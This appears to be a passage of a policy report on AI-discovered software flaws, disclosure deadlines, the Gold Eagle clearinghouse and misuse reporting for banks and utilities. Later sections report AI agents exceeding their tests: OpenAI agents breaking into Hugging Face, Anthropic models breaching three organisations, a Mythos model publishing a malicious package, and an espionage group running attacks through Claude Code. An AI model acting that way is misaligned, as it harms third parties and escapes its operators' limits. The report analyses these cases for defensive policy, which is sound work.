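The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even if the number they exploit stays the same. Suppose that without the model, the firms publish 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14 of them within a month, or 1.4 percent. With the model, the firms publish 2,800 flaws, and attackers ignore all 1,800 extra ones, so the share drops to 0.5 percent. This matches the fall of 0.9 points that Mosk estimates, yet a bank running this software faces the same 14 exploited flaws as before.

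If the firms had instead found half of those 14 before the attackers did, the number would have dropped to seven. Mosk finds no such drop. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the firms' flaws published each month within three months of publication. The number of zero-days did not change significantly. The zero-day share would fall almost automatically here, because vendors learn of many zero-days only when somebody detects an attack, while scanning code finds flaws without a detected attack.

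The counts are too small to settle much. Mosk writes that they rule out a doubling of attacks. His standard errors support this for flaws exploited within three months, where the plausible range runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about 40 percent, but not for flaws exploited within one month, where the range includes more than a doubling. The estimated fall in the share is also fragile, and Mosk calls it "suggestive rather than established". It is statistically significant over one month but not three against the Chinese firms, and over three months but not one against the others.

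It may also be too early to see a benefit. Before the launch, attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used between April and September, so the firms could not have found those flaws first.

Defenders can't tell which of the new flaws attackers will ignore. Many security teams rank patches with the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public score that estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited in the next 30 days. The new flaws scored about as high as older ones. The number of new flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, although this estimate is uncertain. A bank that ranks its patches by these signals therefore has more urgent patches to make, even if the number of attacks stays the same.

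### What the wider counts add

Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major technology organisations. The total was about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly record of about 490 before the Mythos announcement. These counts match Mosk's findings on the direction and timing of the rise, but they cannot show how much of it early access caused. Epoch has no comparison group, and its list mixes Glasswing partners with firms outside the launch group, such as Oracle, Adobe and SAP.

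Oracle's figures show how hard it is to isolate the effect of early access. In Mosk's data, the company averaged 28 flaws a month before April, 67 in April and May, and 719 from June to September. It may have been among the unnamed organisations that joined in June, or it may have used other tools. It also releases fixes every quarter, so one large release could explain much of a single month's jump.

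Until midsummer, most of the increase in published severe flaws was in software from a few very large suppliers. According to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), all organisations that issue CVEs published about 2,900 severe flaws in March and 5,400 in July. Without the 21 large organisations, the count was at least 2,400 in March and about 2,900 in July, a rise of no more than about a fifth. The large organisations' count rose at least fivefold over the same period. The total reached about 8,500 in October, so smaller vendors may have started to catch up.

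Attackers also exploited more flaws across the market as a whole. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, but Google attributes most of the overall growth to flaws that vendors had already disclosed. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam raises the possibility that attackers are finding many zero-days with AI without anyone noticing, though he thinks this is less likely because so many researchers are looking.

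Google's count does not contradict Mosk's, since his covers fewer firms and his comparison ends in May. It also shows why publishing more flaws could hurt organizations that patch slowly. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. A bank that tests patches for two weeks would have been exposed to all six.

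### Reports from organisations that used the models

Most evidence from users comes from technology companies, and much of it reached the public through Anthropic. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, found 2,000 bugs, about 400 of them severe, and said the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

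Mozilla's result is the most informative because the same organisation searched two versions of the same product with two models. The comparison is still not a controlled test, since Mozilla may have spent more time and money on the second search. Aldasoro and colleagues report that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement, which at least confirms that the findings led to repairs.

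Anthropic's totals are harder to use. Security writer Bruce Schneier complains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the company withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. A total of 10,000 flaws also combines flaws in products that thousands of banks run with flaws in code that only one company uses, so a bank can't tell how many affected its own systems. An outside count is smaller but easier to check. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traces 442 CVEs to Anthropic's own researchers and finds that attackers have exploited two. Two cases are too few for a reliable exploitation rate, and VulnCheck sells competing vulnerability data.

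The banks have disclosed much less. S&P Global (2026) reported in May that Goldman Sachs and BNY had also gained access, after JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley. None of the four is quoted on how many flaws it found, how many were false alarms or whether its defences improved. The Dutch bank ING, which did not have the model, was working on temporary protections with vendors that did. UBS also relied on its technology partners. None of these accounts shows how much safer the banks became.

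Public flaw records can't fill this gap. From January 2024 to September 2026, they list no flaws for JPMorgan Chase or the five banks in Mosk's second comparison. The banks' code surely contains some, but a bank that fixes its own payment software has no outside customers to warn, so it has little reason to request a CVE. Mosk's data therefore can't show whether JPMorgan fixed hundreds of flaws with Mythos Preview or none.

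A bank with access could supply the missing evidence without revealing any particular flaw. It could have two models search the same part of its code with the same budget, then publish how many confirmed flaws each found and how many false alarms each raised. Other banks could then judge whether a restricted model was worth applying for.

### Whether defenders without access gained

Early access probably helped cloud customers who didn't have it themselves. Google's researchers note that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without publishing a CVE. These fixes protect customers without any action on their part, and none of them appear in Mosk's or Epoch's counts.

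For software that customers update themselves, the benefit depends on how quickly they install the fixes, which Mosk does not measure. Handling the extra fixes takes less work than the number of flaws suggests, because vendors bundle them. Microsoft disclosed about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 a month from June to September, but it ships most fixes in one monthly release. A bank can therefore test once and fix several hundred flaws within days.

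Suppose a water company can stop its control computers for updates only twice a year. Its software has the same flaws as before, but each published fix now opens a patch gap of up to six months. So far, attackers seem to have ignored most of the extra flaws. That could change as open-weight models make it cheaper to turn a patch into an exploit, and the company would then be worse off than if nobody had found the flaws.

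Defenders that rely on niche software seem to have gained least up to the summer. Their suppliers' code was no weaker than in March, but attackers' tools kept improving while few people with a comparable model were searching that code for flaws. The same is true of software that a bank without access wrote itself, unless the bank checked it with a publicly available model in the meantime.

The change was uneven even among well-known vendors. In Mosk's data, Cisco's monthly disclosures rose from 28 before the launch to 75 between June and September. Fortinet, whose firewalls many organisations use, went from 16 to 8, and Juniper from 9 to 6. A low count may mean that a product is sound or that nobody has searched it thoroughly. A bank can check the same public records for each of its critical suppliers and ask those whose numbers have not changed since April which models they have used and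 on which products.

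## Passing on the vulnerabilities that AI finds

When a model finds a flaw, nobody is safer until the vendor has written a patch and its customers have installed it. Finding flaws used to be the slow part, but on 22 May 2026 Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what the models had found. Banks and utilities come last in this process. The finder could warn them before the patch arrives, but contracts sometimes forbid this, and an early warning can reach attackers.

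### From a private report to an installed patch

Most finders follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which gives the vendor time to repair a flaw before attackers hear of it. One flaw that took this route was in wolfSSL, an open-source cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. Mythos Preview built an exploit that would let an attacker forge security certificates, and so host a fake bank website that looks genuine to customers. For a flaw in a library like this one, the steps are roughly:

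1. The finder reproduces the flaw, checks that nobody has already fixed it, and judges how serious it is.
2. The finder sends a private report to the maintainers, the people who look after the program, with a suggested patch if possible. If they don't answer, an outside coordinator tries to reach them.
3. The maintainers confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a patch, usually with a public notice.
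4. Companies that build the library into their own products add the patch and ship an update.
5. Customers test the update and install it.
6. After a further wait, the finder publishes the full technical details.

A flaw can receive a CVE identifier at almost any point in the disclosure process. *From PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026), an article by the Austrian law firm Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners, explains that a reported flaw doesn't automatically get an identifier, and that a flaw with an identifier may not have a public entry. A bank that watches only the CVE lists will therefore miss some fixes.

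The patch gap opens at the third step and can last a long time, because a bank may run the library inside a network device and have to wait for the device's manufacturer to release an update. Withholding the technical details during that wait protects customers less than it used to, now that Mythos Preview can turn some patches into exploits within hours.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

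By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic did not publish how many of these had patches, but it did give figures for the open-source projects that it scans itself. It had reported 530 severe flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, leaving 86 percent unpatched. It had not yet reported another 827 confirmed severe flaws.

Schneier thought there was "something fishy" about so few patches. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy allowed them, some had probably released patches without a public notice, and many were overloaded. Severe flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

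The first reason no longer explains much. On its disclosure dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 reports to 680 open-source projects, of which 629, or 12 percent, have been patched. The November figures include minor flaws, so they are not directly comparable with those from May, but many of the reports were months old by then. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives the dashboard's count in late August as 421 patches. Maintainers added about three patches a day over the next ten weeks. At that rate they would need about four years to patch the remaining 4,458, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

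That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the reports are mistaken or concern flaws that maintainers will reasonably choose not to fix. However, VulnCheck's count is less favourable than Anthropic's headline total. It counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The headline total has differed from the ledger since at least September, but on either count, most of the reported flaws have no known patch.

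Validation is also a bottleneck. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 candidate flaws, but six outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2 percent of those to be real. That figure includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that maintainers won't fix, so a smaller share leads to useful work.

Anthropic sent most of the reports (3,225 of 5,087) directly to maintainers without this independent review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for them in that form. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says that a human researcher has generally confirmed every finding the company reports. That is hard to reconcile with the dashboard unless Anthropic's staff checked most of the direct reports themselves. Anthropic warns on the dashboard that the direct reports may contain false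 positives.

Maintainers have to do more checking when the finder does less. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service. In the autumn, Anthropic also discovered that many findings it had counted as reported were duplicates of its own earlier ones (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Some maintainers had probably spent time on the same flaw twice.

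Vendors with large security teams cope much better. Kumari reports in *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari* that, according to Anthropic, Google had patched 62 Chrome flaws found by an unreleased Anthropic model. Business customers used Anthropic's scanning tool to patch over 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after its release. Anthropic attributes the speed mainly to these companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. This fits Mosk's finding that the large vendors in Project Glasswing did not become slower at fixing flaws.

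A bank should therefore worry less about its browser than about the small libraries inside its other software. The maintainers of those libraries should soon get some help. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reports that the Linux Foundation and about 20 founding members launched Akrites, a shared response team for critical open-source projects, on 25 June. Akrites has a single disclosure process, and its members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. If it works, a volunteer who receives 40 reports in a week will have professionals to help sort them and write the patches.

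### Deciding what to repair first

Maintainers and banks both need to know which flaws can wait, and the models' own severity ratings are a poor guide. In September, Garrity compared ratings for the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. The outside firms found a similar gap in their May reviews, confirming 62 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated severe as both real and severe.

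Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own code, so the correct severity could be somewhere between the two ratings. But if nine in ten flaws are rated in the top classes, a bank cannot use the ratings to decide which to fix first.

According to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*, Jay Gazlay, who runs vulnerability management at CISA, told a conference on 28 October that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored". He said he wants proof of a flaw's impact before he tells anyone to act. He advised government agencies to concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers already use. He also urged them to keep an inventory of their systems and to require vendors to provide a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product. With both lists, a bank could find out within minutes whether it runs wolfSSL.

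Gazlay's advice is sensible for a team that can install only ten of its 200 waiting patches this week. But a flaw's rank can change. He described how his team used a frontier model to turn a minor flaw in a common piece of software into a serious one. The original flaw could only interrupt a service, but the new one let an attacker run code remotely. A bank that ignores a minor flaw should therefore look at it again when a better model comes out.

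### Shorter deadlines

On 16 November Anthropic announced much shorter disclosure deadlines for vendors, which will apply to flaws it reports from the start of 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) compares the old and new deadlines.

| Anthropic's policy | Reports sent in 2026 | Reports sent from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
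| Publishes a high- or critical-severity flaw after | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publishes any other flaw after | 90 days | 45 days |
| Turns to an outside coordinator if nobody answers after | 30 days | 15 days |
| Waits between a patch and full technical details for | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publishes a flaw that attackers already use after | 7 days | 7 days |

A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, which should help utilities that can rarely stop their control systems. The new policy doesn't cover findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic hasn't said which deadline applies to them.

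Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in other companies' software, is also shortening its disclosure deadline, but more slowly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that the team will cut the deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

Anthropic's argument for the change is that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance each month of discovering a given flaw on their own. After three months of secrecy, there is about a 3 percent chance that they have found it. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20 percent, the three-month chance rises to about 49 percent, and the main effect of secrecy is to keep defenders from learning about the flaw.

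There is reasonable evidence that rediscovery has increased, but it doesn't give a rate. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's reward programme received 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, though the total number of reports has presumably also risen. Garrity found 18 flaws in Anthropic's ledger that had a patch before Anthropic reported them, so somebody else may have found them first.

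Even if rediscovery is common, publishing an unpatched flaw reveals it to every attacker at once. A shorter deadline helps only if it makes vendors patch faster, or if defenders can protect themselves another way, such as by switching off the flawed feature. A large vendor can probably move engineers to the job, but a volunteer with a long queue may not be able to patch any faster. A bank that uses the volunteer's library would then face a public flaw with no patch.

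Anthropic is holding severe reports that have already passed the 90-day limit, and it plans to start publishing them before the new deadlines start. In November it began telling the maintainers that it would publish these reports after 30 more days, so the first could appear in mid-December 2026. Banks should have someone watching the dashboard then, because some of the entries may describe flaws that nobody has fixed.

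### The Glasswing nondisclosure terms

The deadlines apply only to flaws that Anthropic finds. Companies in Project Glasswing were at first under a stricter rule, a nondisclosure agreement that kept what they found with Mythos Preview inside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic told reporters that participants had themselves asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them if their participation became known.

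Both fears were reasonable in April, when almost none of the flaws had patches. But the agreement protected the participants at the expense of everyone else who ran the same software. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for findings to be shared beyond a group that excluded most supervisors.

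In mid-May Anthropic told partners that it was relaxing the terms. Partners may now reveal that they take part and, at their own discretion, share findings, tools, code and good practice with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public. They must still follow responsible disclosure, which means leaving time for a patch and holding back details that would help an attacker.

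News of the change came out on 18 May, the day Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, released a letter asking Anthropic's chief executive to make it. He wrote that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* also reports his example of a large organisation with Mythos access, which he said should be free to warn smaller hospitals or utilities running the same systems. The letter probably didn't cause the change, since Anthropic had begun telling partners about it some days earlier, though others had pressed for it before Gottheimer did.

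Gottheimer also urged OpenAI to do the same in Trusted Access for Cyber. Neither American Banker nor Quartz reports an answer from OpenAI or makes clear whether its programme had a comparable restriction. OpenAI's June rules let approved users use the model only for internal work, but that limit does not settle whether they may share a flaw they find. A bank in the programme should therefore check its contract before it needs to warn anyone.

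It is also unclear how much difference the change made in practice. American Banker says it let JPMorgan formally share findings with smaller banks for the first time. Quartz had already reported that findings from banks with access were reaching community and regional banks. Both reports can be true if bankers had been passing on warnings informally, perhaps without mentioning the model.

The revised terms permit sharing but don't require it, so the public still depends on what Anthropic and its partners choose to release. At the launch in April, Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned. In its 22 May update, it put off most of the detail about partners' findings until their patches were widely installed. The dashboard covers only open-source software, so a bank can't use it to find out how many of the 10,000 severe flaws from May were in commercial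 products it runs, or how many of those still need a patch.

### How the Gold Eagle clearinghouse should work

Partners that want to share vulnerabilities still have to decide whom to tell, and several may find the same flaw. Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse created by Executive Order 14409, is meant to deal with these problems. The Federal Register text describes it as a "voluntary collaboration" with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators. The White House announced its launch on 14 July.

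If an AI developer, a cloud provider and a bank all scan the same open-source library without coordinating, each pays for a scan and the maintainers may receive three reports of the same flaw. Under the order, the clearinghouse would first arrange for one of them to scan the library and the others to scan something else. It would then confirm that the flaw is real, rank it against other flaws, and coordinate the repair and the distribution of the patch.

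Officials have described Gold Eagle's intake system better than its other parts. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a platform that receives outside reports of flaws found with AI. A senior official also told reporters that Gold Eagle would look for flaws itself, using closed models including Mythos. Gazlay said in October that an AI system would sort the incoming reports and pick out those that need closer attention.

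The Treasury manages Gold Eagle. CISA contributes through the Department of Homeland Security, and its vulnerability managers already do similar work for the government. The Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) also takes part, and the NSA has a consulting role under the order. In its launch statement, the White House (2026) credits the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War with working on faster detection and response, but it doesn't explain who validates flaws or who ranks them.

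The choice of the Treasury could help banks more than water utilities, which have no comparable relationship with it. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reads the Treasury Secretary's remarks at the launch as a sign that the administration expects the financial sector to be among the main beneficiaries.

### What Gold Eagle has delivered so far

The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws "from across industries and sectors", but gave no number. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, it also did not name the open-source groups and infrastructure companies taking part. In late October, Gazlay said the platform was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, which describes its planned capacity. Neither statement gives the number of flaws Gold Eagle has confirmed, patches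 it has speeded up or banks that have received anything from it, so outsiders can't judge its results.

*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts interviewed in August considered the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. This seems right, because the backlog is in patching. A clearinghouse can spare maintainers from reading duplicate reports, but somebody still has to write the patch, and the order gives Gold Eagle no power to make a vendor do so. Officials promised full support for open-source maintainers, but the promise is less convincing without a budget.

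Banks' more basic complaint is that they can't tell what they would receive. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists as open questions which operators will see the findings, how long findings will stay among participants, and whether a participant may pass them to customers and other outsiders. Consumer Finance Monitor adds that nobody has explained how a private company joins. It was fair to leave these questions open in the first weeks of a voluntary programme, but a community bank needs answers before it can rely on Gold Eagle.

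A bank that receives a finding might also take on new obligations. Consumer Finance Monitor expects that supervisors may come to treat using Gold Eagle's information as part of sound risk management. If a bank receives 300 warnings and acts on 20, an examiner could later ask about the other 280. Clear rankings would protect the bank by letting it show that it had dealt with the most urgent warnings first. The law firm Steptoe advises companies to consider how they document repairs and whether their communications with the government would stay privileged.

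The other worry is security, since a central store of unpatched flaws would be a valuable target. Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* reports that hackers reached a limited subset of the Treasury's systems. The Treasury took some systems offline at FinCEN, its bureau that holds banks' reports of suspicious transactions, but did not reveal which systems the hackers had reached. Cybernews does not report any link to Gold Eagle, which may be much better protected. But a vendor could reasonably ask how the Treasury stores details of unpatched flaws before sending any to Gold Eagle. One precaution would be to delete the technical details once the vendor has confirmed the flaw, and keep only what is needed to recognise a duplicate.

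### A flaw that two banks share

Suppose a large bank in Project Glasswing uses Mythos Preview to examine a file-transfer program and finds that anyone who can reach the program's administration page can log in without a password. A community bank runs the same program but has no access to the model. The vendor, a small company outside Project Glasswing, has no patch yet.

Before mid-May, the large bank's agreement would have stopped it from warning the community bank. American Banker and Quartz do not mention an exception for outside vendors, although Project Glasswing could hardly have got such flaws fixed without one. If the vendor did hear of the flaw, the community bank would have learned about it from the patch, like every other customer. Until then, it would have left the page open to the internet, although it could have blocked access at its firewall in a few minutes.

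Since May, the large bank has been allowed to warn anyone it chooses, as long as it follows responsible disclosure. It should warn the vendor first, because only the vendor can repair the program. If a core provider runs the program for hundreds of banks, the bank should warn the provider next, because the provider's engineers can close the page for all of them at once.

Whether to tell the community bank directly depends mainly on what it could do with the warning. In this case, the large bank might advise the vendor's customers to let only internal addresses reach the administration page until the vendor releases an update, and the community bank can follow that advice without knowing how the flaw works.

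However, an attacker who sees even this message knows which page to examine and could point a model at it that evening. To illustrate the risk with an invented figure, if each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the message, a warning to five banks leaks about 5 percent of the time, and a warning to 300 banks about 95 percent of the time. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners describe two flaws from November 2026, known together as PHP2Shell, that reportedly became known before the updates were ready.

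Warning the community bank would do harm if the bank had no way to protect itself. For example, if the flaw were in the part of the program that receives customers' files, and the bank could not run its payments without that part, a warning would only increase the risk of the flaw leaking. The large bank should then press the vendor for a patch and stay silent until it is out. It should also stay silent if it hasn't confirmed the flaw, because a false alarm could lead hundreds of banks to shut down a working system.

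Once attackers are using the flaw, secrecy protects very little, and the large bank should warn every customer it can reach, even if the only defence is to switch the program off for a few days. A sector group could spread the warning faster than the bank could by telephone.

Gold Eagle could improve on this in two ways. It might know that another company had reported the same flaw last week and that the vendor was already testing a patch, which would spare the large bank a difficult decision. It could also send the advice about the administration page in the government's name, so that the community bank would take it seriously and the large bank would not have to reveal that it had been exposed.

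But Gold Eagle can warn the community bank only if the bank is on its distribution list, and can send the right warnings only if it knows what software the bank runs. And if Gold Eagle's terms keep findings among participants until a patch is ready, a large bank that reports the flaw there might lose the freedom it gained in May to warn others. The Treasury could prevent this by including a sentence in the terms that lets companies share their own findings after submitting them.

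## Telling defenders about misuse and incidents

A patch fixes one flaw but gives a bank no information about who is trying to break in or how they work. Developers have some of this information because anyone who uses a hosted model for an attack has to send requests to the developer's servers. The public sees a little of it in reports that come out months later and don't name targets. Banks and utilities have no general right to more specific information, even when the developer's own AI agent carried out the intrusion.

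### What a developer can see

Suppose a thief uses a hosted model to prepare an attack on a regional bank. On Monday he asks it for a program that copies saved passwords, and on Tuesday for a version that antivirus software is less likely to detect. On Wednesday he pastes in a list of the bank's employees and asks for an email that appears to come from its IT desk. The developer's records now contain his requests, the finished program, the employees' names, his payment details and his internet address. The bank sees no sign of the attack until the email arrives on Thursday. It may then find an unfamiliar program on one computer, but not know who wrote it or which other banks might be targets.

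The bank soon knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether the program ran and what data the thief took. The developer also can't see what the thief does if he switches to an open-weight model. Information from the bank is therefore useful to the developer too. If the bank sent the developer a copy of the program, the developer could look for the account that produced it, ban the account and warn the other banks on the thief's list.

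### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The most detailed public account of such records is Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, which Crisanto and colleagues cite. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic reviewed a year of bans and selected the accounts it knew enough about to analyse. It summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack methods and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts several hundred techniques under 14 broad aims, called tactics.

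Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, which would give a zero to someone who built working malware but had no known victim. Adding them is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but a bank can't use the score to judge how likely an attack is to succeed.

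Most of these people used Claude to prepare. About 67 percent wrote malware with it, while only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between machines inside a victim's network. The largest category was defence evasion, at 84.4 percent of accounts, which includes hiding from security software and impairing the victim's defences. Impairing defences, the aim that Crisanto and colleagues single out, appeared in 54.9 percent of accounts.

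Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33 percent in the first half of the year to about 56 percent in the second. Use of the model to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9 percent, and use for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. The paper interprets this as a shift from breaking into networks towards working inside them, including by less skilled people.

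That interpretation is plausible but uncertain. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk scores. Their finding that lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk user also seems to result partly from the scoring, which gives such techniques the highest weights. They don't report the total number of banned accounts, so readers can't tell how typical these 832 are or how fast misuse is growing.

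The most dangerous user in the study was the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The group built software that let Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, run attack tools and choose its next steps with little human help. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. But it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each used. MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that runs a whole attack, and Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to add such behaviour.

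### What a bank can do with the study

A bank can use the study to decide which alarms to set first. An intruder who lists every user account, copies stored passwords and logs in to a second machine leaves traces on the bank's systems, whether or not they use an AI model. The rise in account discovery is a reason to set an alarm for any staff computer that unexpectedly requests the full list of users. The espionage case is a reason to check whether someone can disconnect a machine in the middle of the night, because an AI agent can keep working while its operator sleeps.

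The study also warns against security teams' common practice of treating a wide range of techniques as a sign of a skilled attacker. In Anthropic's data, the least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. A bank that sees 16 techniques in one break-in can no longer assume that it faces a professional group.

But the public report contains no indicators, such as the internet addresses attackers used or the digital fingerprints of their malware. A bank could load indicators into its monitoring system in minutes and find out whether the same attackers had already reached its systems. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic continually shares indicators and findings with partners in government and industry. They don't name the partners, so a small bank can't tell whether any of them would pass a warning on to it.

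The report doesn't break the targets down by industry either. If 200 of the 832 accounts had targeted banks and three had targeted water companies, banks and water companies would both want to know. A count by industry wouldn't identify anyone, and Anthropic could add it to the next edition with little effort.

The report came out on 3 June 2026, almost 15 months after Anthropic banned one of the accounts it describes, in March 2025. Even the newest cases were about two months old. Such delays hardly matter for general trends, but they can make a server address useless, because criminals can replace one in a day. Many of the users were still preparing their attacks, so a prompt private warning might sometimes have reached the victim before the attack. The report doesn't show how often Anthropic could identify the intended victim.

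### When the developer's own agents break in

Break-ins by a developer's own agents differ from misuse because the developer has no customer's privacy to protect, should have a full record of what its agent did, and bears some responsibility for the damage. The table gives the dates for two of the 2026 cases.

| Case | Break-in | Developer's discovery | Notice to the victim | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
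| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face already knew by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Anthropic models at three organisations | During tests dating back to April | By 30 July | – | 30 July |

The dates for the first case come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune, and the dates for the second come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's agents, were being tested on their hacking skills, and Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to misconfigured tests.

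Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face already knew about the break-in, so a rule requiring OpenAI to notify the victim within an hour of discovery could only have helped it learn sooner who was responsible. Faster detection by OpenAI would have helped more, and so would a way for victims to ask developers for help. A bank that sees an intruder working at machine speed could send the source addresses to each large developer and ask whether the traffic came from that developer's systems. A developer with good logs should be able to answer the same day, and could then shut down any of its agents that were involved.

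Late warnings can also leave stolen passwords usable. In the Anthropic case, if a model broke in during April and the victim heard nothing until the end of July, any stolen password would have stayed valid for more than three months. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, so a developer may have to warn organisations that its agent never targeted.

Victims also need to hear about an incident before the investigation ends. The detailed reports on Hugging Face appeared 37 days after OpenAI's discovery, which is reasonable for a thorough account. A bank in the same position would first want to know which of its machines the agents reached, which passwords they used and whether they were still active. A developer could send those facts in a few lines and explain the causes later.

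### Who is owed a report

Two American states and the European Union have rules that require developers to report some incidents. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the binding AI Act.

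| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline once the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, if there is imminent danger to life | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | New York State | 72 hours |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days |
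| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |

None of these rules requires the developer to tell a bank, a utility or even the victim. California's emergency office may pass reports to other state agencies and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without names, but this will be of little use to a bank that needs to block an attacker's address immediately.

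The definitions also exclude most of what banks worry about. SB 53 covers incidents such as a loss of control that injures or kills someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers would not normally have to report a thief who used a model to steal $5 million from a bank. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

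Even if all three rules had applied to that break-in, they would not have produced an early warning. The deadlines, counted from OpenAI's discovery on 20 July, would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July in the EU and 4 August in California, all after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July.

These laws were written mainly to let governments oversee developers. To protect defenders too, a legislature could require developers to notify any organisation whose systems their model has entered, with a deadline measured in hours and no minimum amount of damage. Developers would have little reason to object, since the victim is entitled to know and such cases should be rare.

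### Is the 2015 information-sharing Act in force?

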